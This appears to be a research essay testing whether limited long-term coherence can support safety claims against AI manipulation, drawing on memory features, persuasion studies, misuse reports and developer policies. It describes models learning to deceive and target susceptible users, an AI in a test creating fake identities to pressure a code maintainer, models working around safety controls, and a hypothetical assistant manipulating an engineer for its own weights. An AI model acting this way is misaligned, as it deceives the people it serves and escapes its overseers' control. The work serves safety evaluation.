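Summaries, notes and retrieval are part of the product built around a model, so testing the model alone would not detect changes to them.

In early 2026, two AI companies extended chatbot memory to free users. In February, Google began to give free users of Gemini memory of their past chats, everywhere except Europe, as 9to5Google (2026) reported. On 2 March, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to free users, a feature that ChatGPT's free plan already had, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). From that day, a safety claim could no longer rely on Claude's free version being unable to remember a person from one conversation to the next.

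In June, OpenAI began releasing a rebuilt memory system for ChatGPT, described in *Dreaming*. A background process now goes through past conversations and revises what the system remembers. For example, if a note says that someone is going to Singapore in July, the process changes it after the trip to say that they went. These revisions are meant to prevent the mistake Merin and colleagues saw most often, which was treating old information as current. OpenAI reports that the new system recalls facts about the user better than its earlier systems did, but it does not say whether the underlying model stayed the same, so some of the gain may come from a different model.

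The older version of Claude's memory, which a few organisations still use, updates its summary every 24 hours. The newer one saves facts during a conversation for use in the next one. Anthropic then merged the memory of Claude's chat with that of Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, as The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reported. The merger did not include Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

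Several major assistants now keep memory unless the user turns it off. Memory is on by default on all of Claude's personal plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google set the same default when it brought Gemini's memory to Britain (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). OpenAI's announcement describes memory that works automatically but doesn't give the default setting. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, lists memory among the features of Grok and Perplexity, and Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, reports that it spread to Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's assistant in early 2025.

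Workplace defaults are less uniform. In most organisations that joined Claude on or after 31 October 2026, memory is on by default for each member. In older ones, members have to turn it on themselves. A claim that the assistant lacks continuity could therefore be true at one company and false at another that uses the same model for the same work, because they opened their accounts on different dates.

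Anthropic also limits what Claude remembers. By default, Claude does not save information about a user's health, religion or politics, which would be valuable to someone trying to change that user's loyalties. It does save a person's role, projects, colleagues and working style, and the campaign against the engineer needs little else. Users can read and delete these entries. The owners of an organisation's account cannot view members' memories in the same way, although data exports include them. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it, so a reviewer could find a suspicious note but not the conversation that would explain it.

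Memory can outlast a model, too. In March, Google introduced a way to import memories from other assistants into Gemini (*Make the switch*, 2026). A newly installed model can therefore start with months of information about a person it has never dealt with. A developer who tests the new model with an empty memory would miss this. Ding and colleagues argue more generally that checking one session at a time no longer works once stored information can influence later sessions.

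Memory could greatly shorten the time a claim holds. The office campaign with preparation came to 23 hours of work and gave a claim that would last nine months. If memory lets the assistant split the campaign into twenty separate jobs of about 70 minutes each, the longest piece of connected work becomes twenty times shorter. That is 4.3 doublings, or more than 15 months at METR's current doubling time, so the claim would already have expired. The calculation assumes that the assistant can repair a bad conversation in the next one, but a single mistake that sent the engineer to the security team would still end the campaign.

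A developer could make the claim conditional on memory staying off. That would be reasonable for an internal assistant whose settings the developer controls, but weaker for a public product, because users can paste in old notes or connect the assistant to their email, which already records what people said and when.

### How training rewards persistence

An agent with a good memory still has to keep working when something goes wrong. Developers teach this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

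During training, a model might make 16 attempts to repair a piece of software. In 14 of them, it makes a change, gets an error and gives up or declares success. In the other two, it reads the error, undoes the change, tries something else and passes the tests. Training then reinforces what the model did in those two attempts, including undoing the failed change. The model learns to persist without anyone telling it to, because persistence helped those attempts succeed.

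The method becomes harder to use as tasks get longer, because a single score at the end gives less information about what went right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found this problem in research on both training and testing. If a model completes a task once in a thousand attempts, 16 attempts will all fail about 98% of the time, leaving training with nothing to reinforce. Researchers therefore score the steps along the way. Developers can also start with tasks that the model sometimes completes and lengthen them as it improves, which gradually extends the coherence limit.

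Training can also improve memory directly. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether shortening an agent's history at a given point would be safe or harmful. On new coding examples, it ranked safe cuts above harmful ones almost perfectly. A developer could use those scores as a reward to teach an agent what to keep.

### Whether training caused the faster trend

Since 2024, the best time horizons on METR's tasks have grown about twice as fast as the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months. The leading explanation, which fits the timing, is that developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, especially for reasoning and coding.

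If this is right, the faster trend may not last. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. Scaling up reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by a further 83%, and a third makes it more than five times larger. The first two increases are affordable, but later ones have to wait for the whole budget to grow. On this account, horizons have had a temporary boost, and growth should fall back towards one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

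Coherence claims would last considerably longer if progress slowed. The claim about a 160-hour campaign, which would last 19 months at the present pace, would last about 37 months if the doubling time returned to seven months immediately, and about 26 months if it did so a year from now.

There are other possible explanations. Ord has argued that much of the recent progress came from letting models reason for longer when they answer, which raises the cost of each use rather than the cost of training. Fithian's analysis suggests that part of the speed-up on METR's tasks came from an easy stretch between task lengths of two and 30 minutes. This stretch cannot fully explain the speed-up, because Epoch AI's general index of capabilities also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024.

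So far, METR's measurements do not show the slowdown. Even the top of the interval around its November estimate is well below seven months. A trend fitted to many models would be slow to reveal a change in the newest ones, so the slowdown may have begun unnoticed. It would still be unwise to extend a safety claim based on a forecast that the latest data do not support. AI systems' own contribution to research could also offset the slowdown.

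### Whether the training carries over to manipulation

The main reason for doubt is that a manipulator gets slow and unclear feedback. A developer can run thousands of attempts at a software repair in parallel and score each one within minutes. A campaign against a real person produces one result after a month, and it may be unclear which of twenty conversations caused it.

There is some evidence that skills learned from coding do not transfer to other work. Xu and colleagues' memory judge was very accurate on new coding examples but close to chance overall on web tasks and on memory methods it had not seen. But it was a tiny model trained for one narrow task. The large models that traded for a simulated year on Vending-Bench stayed coherent in work that looks little like programming. Their developers may also have trained them on business simulations, so the result does not prove that coding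 practice was enough.

General habits are the most likely to carry over, such as keeping a record, or noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. A model would probably need more direct practice to become very good at knowing what will persuade a particular engineer.

Simulated people could provide that practice. If each exchange took ten seconds, a four-week campaign of twenty conversations with a simulated engineer, each ten exchanges long, would take 33 minutes. A thousand copies could run at once. Much of the necessary software already exists. MOMENTO simulates users whose goals and preferences change between sessions, and MEMGYM includes conversations with simulated customers and releases recorded runs for training. These projects reward helpful service, but a company could use a very similar set-up to reward sales or disclosures instead.

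Merin and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users do not always behave realistically. A model trained on them might learn phrases that reliably persuade another language model but not a person. Real users can also supply a reward by rating an answer or renewing a subscription. Renewals are particularly relevant because they can reflect weeks of contact.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) reports the clearest experiment on this kind of reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety training, or using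 another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

These experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate users without its developer intending to train manipulation or even knowing how to score it. They do not show that a model can learn a plan whose reward comes only after a month, because the reward came from users' reactions to a conversation. Tests can easily miss the manipulation because the models selectively targeted susceptible users. If 2% of people are susceptible, a test with 50 randomly chosen participants has a 36% chance of including no susceptible people.

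Persistent memory could let such targeting continue across conversations. A model that has to identify susceptible people afresh each time will sometimes fail, but an assistant with memory could store the signs it noticed and use them the next day. OpenAI's memory tests give a model credit for tailoring its answer to facts about the user, such as a preference for quiet restaurants. This skill is useful in an assistant, but manipulation also requires it. A developer who rewards personalisation and user approval in the same training run should not assume that a transfer factor measured before that run still applies.

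## Studies of people and reports from real use

The coherence claim assumes that serious harm through manipulation takes a long campaign that the manipulator must keep coherent. If a single conversation can change what someone does, a model that remembers nothing between conversations can still cause harm. If the change also lasts, the model's next conversation starts with someone already partly persuaded. Researchers can test both possibilities on people, and developers' reports of misuse provide a rougher check.

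### What a single conversation can do

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an early and influential experiment in which about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

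GPT-4 Turbo did not need memory to achieve this, because the change was in the people. But it was arguing for the truth and could use accurate evidence. A manipulator often has to defend a story that the target can check, so the effects of manipulation may not last as long.

Political opinions drift back faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults that compared people who had talked to a language model for two to ten turns with people who had not. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies an effect of about ten points for the conversation and seven for the message. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

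The 200-word message had about 70% of the effect of a whole conversation, or about two-thirds with the newer GPT-4.5. This is awkward for a safety claim based on limited coherence, because writing such a message takes no memory of the reader and no plan for the next day.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up. In three of its studies, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after a conversation, with a median of ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a fourth study, 1,528 people talked to an AI and 1,019 to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

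The protection people get from persuasion fading over time depends on what the manipulator wants. Changing someone's political loyalties requires sustaining the new opinion, probably through further contact, but getting a password only requires the target to stay persuaded long enough to type it. Similarly, if the engineer grants the assistant access to the logs on Tuesday and has doubts on Thursday, the assistant will already have read them.

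Right after the conversation, the AI's effect was more than 75% larger than that of human persuaders. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that AI is much worse than a skilled person at the individual conversations in a campaign. If the transfer factor is large, the difficulty must be in connecting one conversation to the next.

Persuasion can be far stronger when people do not care much about the outcome. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book. Picking at random among five would have given the sponsored book 20% of the time, and 22% of people chose it in the condition with the least influence. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% did, and 41% did in the weakest of the three persuasion conditions.

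Book choices and political opinions are measured on different scales, so the two effects can't be compared exactly. But many workplace requests are more like choosing a book than forming a political opinion. A busy engineer may have no strong view on who can read a system log, and most requests in the office campaign look this harmless. The request for the weights is the exception, and studies of low-stakes choices provide little evidence about whether she would agree to it.

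### What these experiments leave open

Most of this research measures opinions, and people can report a new opinion without facing any consequences. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also tests some decisions that have real-world stakes. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. They separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) and how much its manipulation changes what people believe and do (its efficacy).

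A coherence claim is about efficacy, or how well a model could deceive people. The results on Vending-Bench showed that how often a model deceives is a poor guide to this. Google DeepMind also examined which manipulative techniques were associated with changes in the participants. If certain techniques account for most of the effect, a developer could check whether they depend on remembering earlier conversations. Flattery or false urgency would not, but exploiting something a person confided the week before would.

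Consent could bias the results in either direction. Participants have agreed to talk to the system and usually stay until the end, whereas a real target can ignore a message or ask a colleague about it. But researchers cannot ethically threaten participants, exploit a bereavement or drain their savings, and real manipulators use such methods because they work. The experiments may therefore overstate how easily an AI gets people's attention and understate what it could do once they are paying attention.

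Averages also don't show how much individual people were swayed. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a great deal. The two might have much the same effect on an election, but a manipulator inside a company may need to persuade only one person.

### Whether repeated contact adds anything

No study from 2026 appears to have directly compared repeated contact with a single conversation. The nearest is *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset from 770 people chosen to represent the adult population of Italy. They talked to AI systems in four waves, producing more than 30,000 turns, or about ten per person in each wave. *Talk2AI* measured persuasion after every session, so researchers can trace how a person's response changes. Its review of earlier work suggests that repeated conversations probably affect people's certainty and their view of the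 AI to varying degrees.

A simple calculation shows how the effects of repeated conversations might add up. Suppose that 40% of a conversation's effect remains after four weeks, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found, and that the effect shrinks by the same proportion each week. Right after the last of four weekly conversations, the combined effect would be 2.9 times that of one conversation. With one conversation every four weeks, it would never exceed 1.7 times.

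The real pattern probably favours the manipulator more than a steady loss of 60% a month would. At that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that about 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. The studies covered different people and topics, but together they suggest that part of the effect fades quickly and the rest much more slowly.

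The model needs no memory for any of this, because the effects build up in the target. But the calculation assumes that each conversation works as well as the first. A model without memory might make the same argument four times, and the target might notice and get bored. With memory, the model could try something new or return to a point that had worked.

An experiment could measure how much repetition and memory add to persuasion by randomly assigning people to one conversation, four conversations with a model that starts afresh each time, or four with a model that remembers the earlier ones. If memory made little difference, the premise that a long campaign requires sustained coherence would be false for that kind of persuasion, whatever the model's time horizon. If repetition increased persuasion only when the model had memory, the premise would have its first direct support. The experiment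 would also cost much less than testing whether a model can obtain real secrets.

Longer trials of ordinary chatbot use show that people return to the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people.

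Participants chose how much to use the chatbots, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The chatbots also weren't trying to persuade anyone. But the trial lasted as long as the campaign against the engineer, and a patient manipulator would try to make users dependent. That would take less effort with a heavy user who had already come to rely on an assistant.

### Who holds the plan when the model forgets

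A manipulation campaign can work in three ways even if the model has poor memory. A single contact may have lasting effects, as in the experiment on conspiracy theories. The target may return and tell the model what happened before. A human operator or ordinary software may also keep track of the plan and give the model one small task at a time.

Users remind assistants of earlier conversations without thinking about it. The engineer might start on Monday by writing that the log access had saved her a day and asking what else would help. From that message alone, a model with no memory could infer that she granted the access, is pleased, and is open to another request. It would have no record of the lies it had told her, but it would not need many of them to keep manipulating her.

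One small documented case of fraud is a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that OpenAI named "Date Bait" and describes in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Social media adverts led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code, so the victim himself carried the link from one conversation to the next.

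Another group in the same report posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier frauds. The victims already knew what they had lost and badly wanted it back, so the fraudsters only had to make their story fit what had already happened.

After the receptionist stage, Date Bait relied mainly on people to keep track of the plan. On Telegram, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated messages. Once a victim trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each costing more than the last. The gang had separate teams for finding victims, receiving them and supervising the work. ChatGPT wrote the gang's daily reports, which listed each victim's status, the staff assigned to him and an estimate of the final payment the gang could take.

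The operation kept track of its victims in reports, so no model had to remember a victim for a month, and each request to ChatGPT could be as small as translating a message. The handover from receptionist to mentor also hid inconsistencies, because a victim who would be suspicious if his girlfriend's style changed overnight has no reason to expect two members of staff to write alike.

OpenAI estimated that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The gang's messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

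Software can do more of the planning than it did in Date Bait. In 2025, Anthropic found a commercial influence operation in which Claude wrote posts and also made tactical decisions for more than 100 automated social media accounts, according to *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns*. A professional group was selling influence as a service to multiple clients, and its work began before any one conversation with Claude and continued after it ended.

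Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more automated case. A group of Russian-speaking hackers, whom Anthropic linked to espionage, built AI workflows that registered web domains, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until it was no longer detected. In the email operation, the human operator stepped in mainly to edit the written instructions the agents followed.

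The hackers' operation ran for a long time, but each email had to deceive its reader only once. A set of instructions and a loop that kept running them sustained the operation. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, including ministries, embassies and defence companies.

All the cases with an operator concern misuse. They would refute a claim that nobody could use a model to run a manipulation campaign, but not a claim that a misaligned model acting alone couldn't run one, because it would have no supervisors keeping records for it. A developer has to say which claim it is making. "The model cannot sustain a manipulation campaign" covers both, and for models like those in Date Bait, only the claim about a model acting alone could be true.

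### Models acting without an accomplice

A model acting alone might still get help from other copies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared message board. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that summer organising themselves again after being wiped out, which suggests that continuity can pass between instances without a human carrying it.

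The closest thing to a real manipulation attempt by a model without a human accomplice came in a hacking exercise, when the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, the model went to GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created fake identities there and used them to press the maintainer of a real project to approve malicious code, as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty.

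A maintainer is in much the same position as the engineer, because one approval can let an attacker in. Earning that approval honestly might take months of useful contributions. Mythos 5 tried to avoid that wait by making it look as if other people agreed. The attempt counts against the premise that serious manipulation has to take a long time, although the project did not accept the code.

A single failure is weak evidence that a model cannot succeed, because a model that succeeded in a third of such attempts would still fail its first one two times out of three. The institute reviewed 122 runs of the exercise across several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of them. It listed 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. It accepted that its setup of the exercise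 had partly enabled the behaviour.

Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found no strategic deception over long periods. The model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, apparently to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

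This is one of the few sources of evidence on what a model does with real colleagues over weeks of work, but a successful deception would not show up in it. The same document ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As that ability grows, a clean monitoring record becomes less informative about sustained manipulation.

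### A test that simulates a multi-week campaign

Anthropic also tests whether a model could run an influence operation with almost no human help. The model receives instructions to run a campaign over several simulated weeks. It has tools to create or acquire accounts, post, and track results on several simulated social media platforms. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, so the model has to adapt. The goal is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario, and to find and inflame divisions within a country in the other.

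Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. The harder levels have more fake personas, more platforms and longer campaigns. To measure ability and not willingness, it uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. The median scores at the highest level, out of 32, were:

| Model (helpful-only version) | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
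|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5 as "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. On 1 September, it placed Mythos 5.1 in the range associated with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. To meet that threshold, a model must run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and must build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing.

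At METR's current doubling time, the best time horizon would grow by less than 50% in two months. In the polarisation scenario, the scores that led to the two verdicts differ by only 2.5 points. A developer who took "well below" to mean a wide margin would have lost that margin with the next major model.

Anthropic called the result inconclusive as to whether Mythos 5.1 had passed the threshold. The model's scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between levels of ability. Claude simulated the social media users, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or whether their beliefs would stay changed. The fully trained model refused both tasks.

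Anthropic's caution is reasonable if the question is whether the model is dangerous. But a developer making a coherence claim has to show that the model cannot do something, so an inconclusive result fails to support the claim. Mythos 5.1 also passed the part of the test that the claim depends on, by keeping a multi-week campaign going through bans and limits. How persuasive it would be to humans is still an open question.

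This test still differs from the office case. An influence operation can replace a lost account, and most of its audience never looks at last week's posts, whereas the engineer talks to one assistant and remembers what it has said. Success in the simulation is good evidence that the model can keep managing a large operation over time, but much weaker evidence that it could keep one deception consistent for one attentive person.

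### How far to trust reports of misuse

Reports from developers describe real victims and real money, but they are poor evidence of how much the AI contributed. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and it attributed most of the difference to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. In Date Bait, targeted advertising seems to have been important in attracting victims.

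The premise that serious harm takes time has some support in the case of mass influence, because an account with a large following usually takes months or years to build, and fluent text does not shorten that time much. But operators can buy an established account, and an assistant inside a company starts with an audience that has to listen to it.

A Chinese operation in the same OpenAI report suggests that a campaign may depend little on any one model. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. Human staff kept the effort coherent even though one company's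 model had refused to help.

OpenAI and Anthropic can report only what they detect on their own services, so their reports must miss a great deal, including manipulation that uses locally run models. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used false journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages. An operation that contradicts itself or reuses text is easier to catch than one that stays consistent for months. The known cases may therefore make AI-assisted manipulation look less coherent than it is.

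The reports also lag behind the technology. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, the most capable models Anthropic had released. The report says its cases are unusually notable rather than typical, so even the worst misuse Anthropic chose to publish almost all involved less capable models.

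Anthropic's previous threat report appeared in November 2025, ten months earlier. At METR's current doubling time, the longest time horizon grows about sevenfold in ten months. A developer who maintains a coherence claim until a threat report contradicts it could be relying on cases involving models whose horizons were a small fraction of the current best.

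## What developers' policies and the law already require

The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have no rules specifically for safety claims based on limited long-term coherence, and neither does the law in Europe or California. A developer relying on such a claim would have to retest it only when a more general rule applied, such as one covering new models or setting a maximum interval between reports.

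Which rule applies depends partly on whose goal the manipulation serves. Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the term "harmful manipulation" mainly for cases in which people misuse a model, for example to interfere in an election. An assistant that manipulates an engineer to get its own weights is pursuing its own goal, so their rules on misalignment or loss of control apply instead. A developer could therefore follow every rule on harmful manipulation without ever testing whether its assistant would manipulate an engineer in this way.

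### Anthropic's risk reports

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of improvements made since a model's main training. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The original 2023 policy had allowed only three months. Anthropic (2026) says it once finished a round of tests three days late and lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. The original policy also required a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped that number in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed.

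Under the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

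These triggers apply to models, not the products built around them. If Anthropic switched on persistent memory for an existing model the day after a risk report, the policy would not clearly require a new analysis before the next report, which could be six months away.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last applies to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so it would cover the assistant in the engineer's office. At first, the safety argument for such a system may "rely heavily on capability limitations", which could include limited long-term coherence. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to need other support, such as monitoring, code review, and evidence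 that the model is not inclined to deceive people.

This policy sets no separate threshold for manipulation. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1's simulated influence campaigns against a threshold from outside the policy, so reaching that threshold would not by itself trigger any of the policy's duties.

A failed claim would not necessarily stop a release either. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, it treats its recommendations for the whole industry as aims it cannot commit to meeting alone. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for giving up earlier commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic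 Versus Anthropic*).

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is based on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation the previous September. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, and severe harm would be likely to result. A representative told Axios that the company's new tests for this ability involved human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

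Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It also recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach the level, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This expectation resembles the first premise of the coherence claim, and both are more plausible for manipulation that aims to shift public opinion than for manipulation that aims to obtain a password.

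Below each critical level, the company sets an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A coherence claim needs this kind of buffer. The framework allows more frequent tests if progress is faster than expected. But if a model reaches an alert threshold and the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold instead of adding safeguards.

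Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. DeepMind's framework sets no maximum interval between tests of a model, although the company reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

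Its tests are supposed to include the tools and software people are likely to build around a model. Such tests could reveal the effect of memory before anyone switches it on, but only if the testers guess correctly what form the memory will take. The experiments on memory systems suggest that guessing correctly is hard, since two systems given the same evidence could produce very different results.

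Under the framework, a model that reaches no critical level is an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute much to severe harm. This is an inability argument, but the framework requires a safety case only once a model reaches a critical level. A claim that a model below that level has limited coherence would therefore need no safety case, although a well-argued safety case would be most useful for such a model.

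The misaligned assistant falls under a separate, lower level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, the company carries out periodic assessments that include risky uses inside Google, but the framework does not specify how often. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent critique, calls the April version an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

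### OpenAI and the dropped category

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*, so persuasion no longer has a High or Critical threshold. For the risks still tracked, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development.

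OpenAI said it stopped tracking persuasion because the risk did not meet its framework's criteria for severe harm. It said it would address the problem through usage rules for its products and investigations of misuse. Critics objected that language models were becoming more persuasive just as the tracking ended.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but manipulation is the only one of the four risks without capability tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

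This argument has some force for influence operations, because no test of the model alone can measure how far an account's popularity will spread a post. But monitoring detects manipulation only after it has begun, and only on OpenAI's own service. It also cannot support a claim about what a model is unable to do.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control relate more directly to coherence claims. In the second tier, a model can carry out complex, sustained tasks about as well as an expert and reliably evade detection. In the third, it can work alone for extended periods while escaping human control. A developer could try to argue that limited coherence keeps a model out of these tiers, but OpenAI describes them as largely exploratory too.

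OpenAI also acknowledges that better scaffolding and testing methods may reveal more ability later, so it treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is a difficulty for any inability argument, including one based on limited coherence, because such an argument needs an upper bound.

### Duties in Europe and California

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of the risks to assess. OpenAI says the code requires it to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, a serious incident, and a use or integration that materially increases the risk.

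The last example could include persistent memory if OpenAI had justified a release by claiming that the model forgot people between conversations. But OpenAI would have to notice that persistent memory affected that claim, and without tiers for manipulation, it would have no defined level to compare a new result with.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It can decide against an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work on a model that is about to be replaced by one with its own report, but customers may keep using the old model with new tools while its report stays out of date.

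When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". A developer making a safety claim based on limited coherence could include a new memory feature or a certain time horizon among these conditions. If someone checked the list, the developer would then have a specific trigger for reviewing the claim instead of a vague duty to notice changes.

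California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are the part of the law most relevant to an assistant used inside an AI company, but the law does not require the company to test for manipulation.

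The law is aimed at catastrophes. OpenAI's definition of risk for its legal duties includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A romance scam like Date Bait that took $10,000 a day would need about 274 years to cause $1 billion in losses. A model that manipulated an engineer to escape its developer's control would be closer to the kind of danger the law is meant to prevent.

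### The rules compared

| Rules | What triggers a new assessment or report | Longest interval | Is manipulation covered? | Does a change in memory or tools count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | Six months | No separate threshold | Not by itself |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a version whose new abilities could undermine the earlier assessment | None stated for a model | Yes, at an exploratory level for misuse | Tests should anticipate it, but it is not a stated trigger |
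| OpenAI, applying the EU code | Evidence that materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk | Six months, with exceptions | Yes, but without tiers | Yes, if it materially increases the risk |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | One year for the framework | Not named | Only if it substantially modifies the model |

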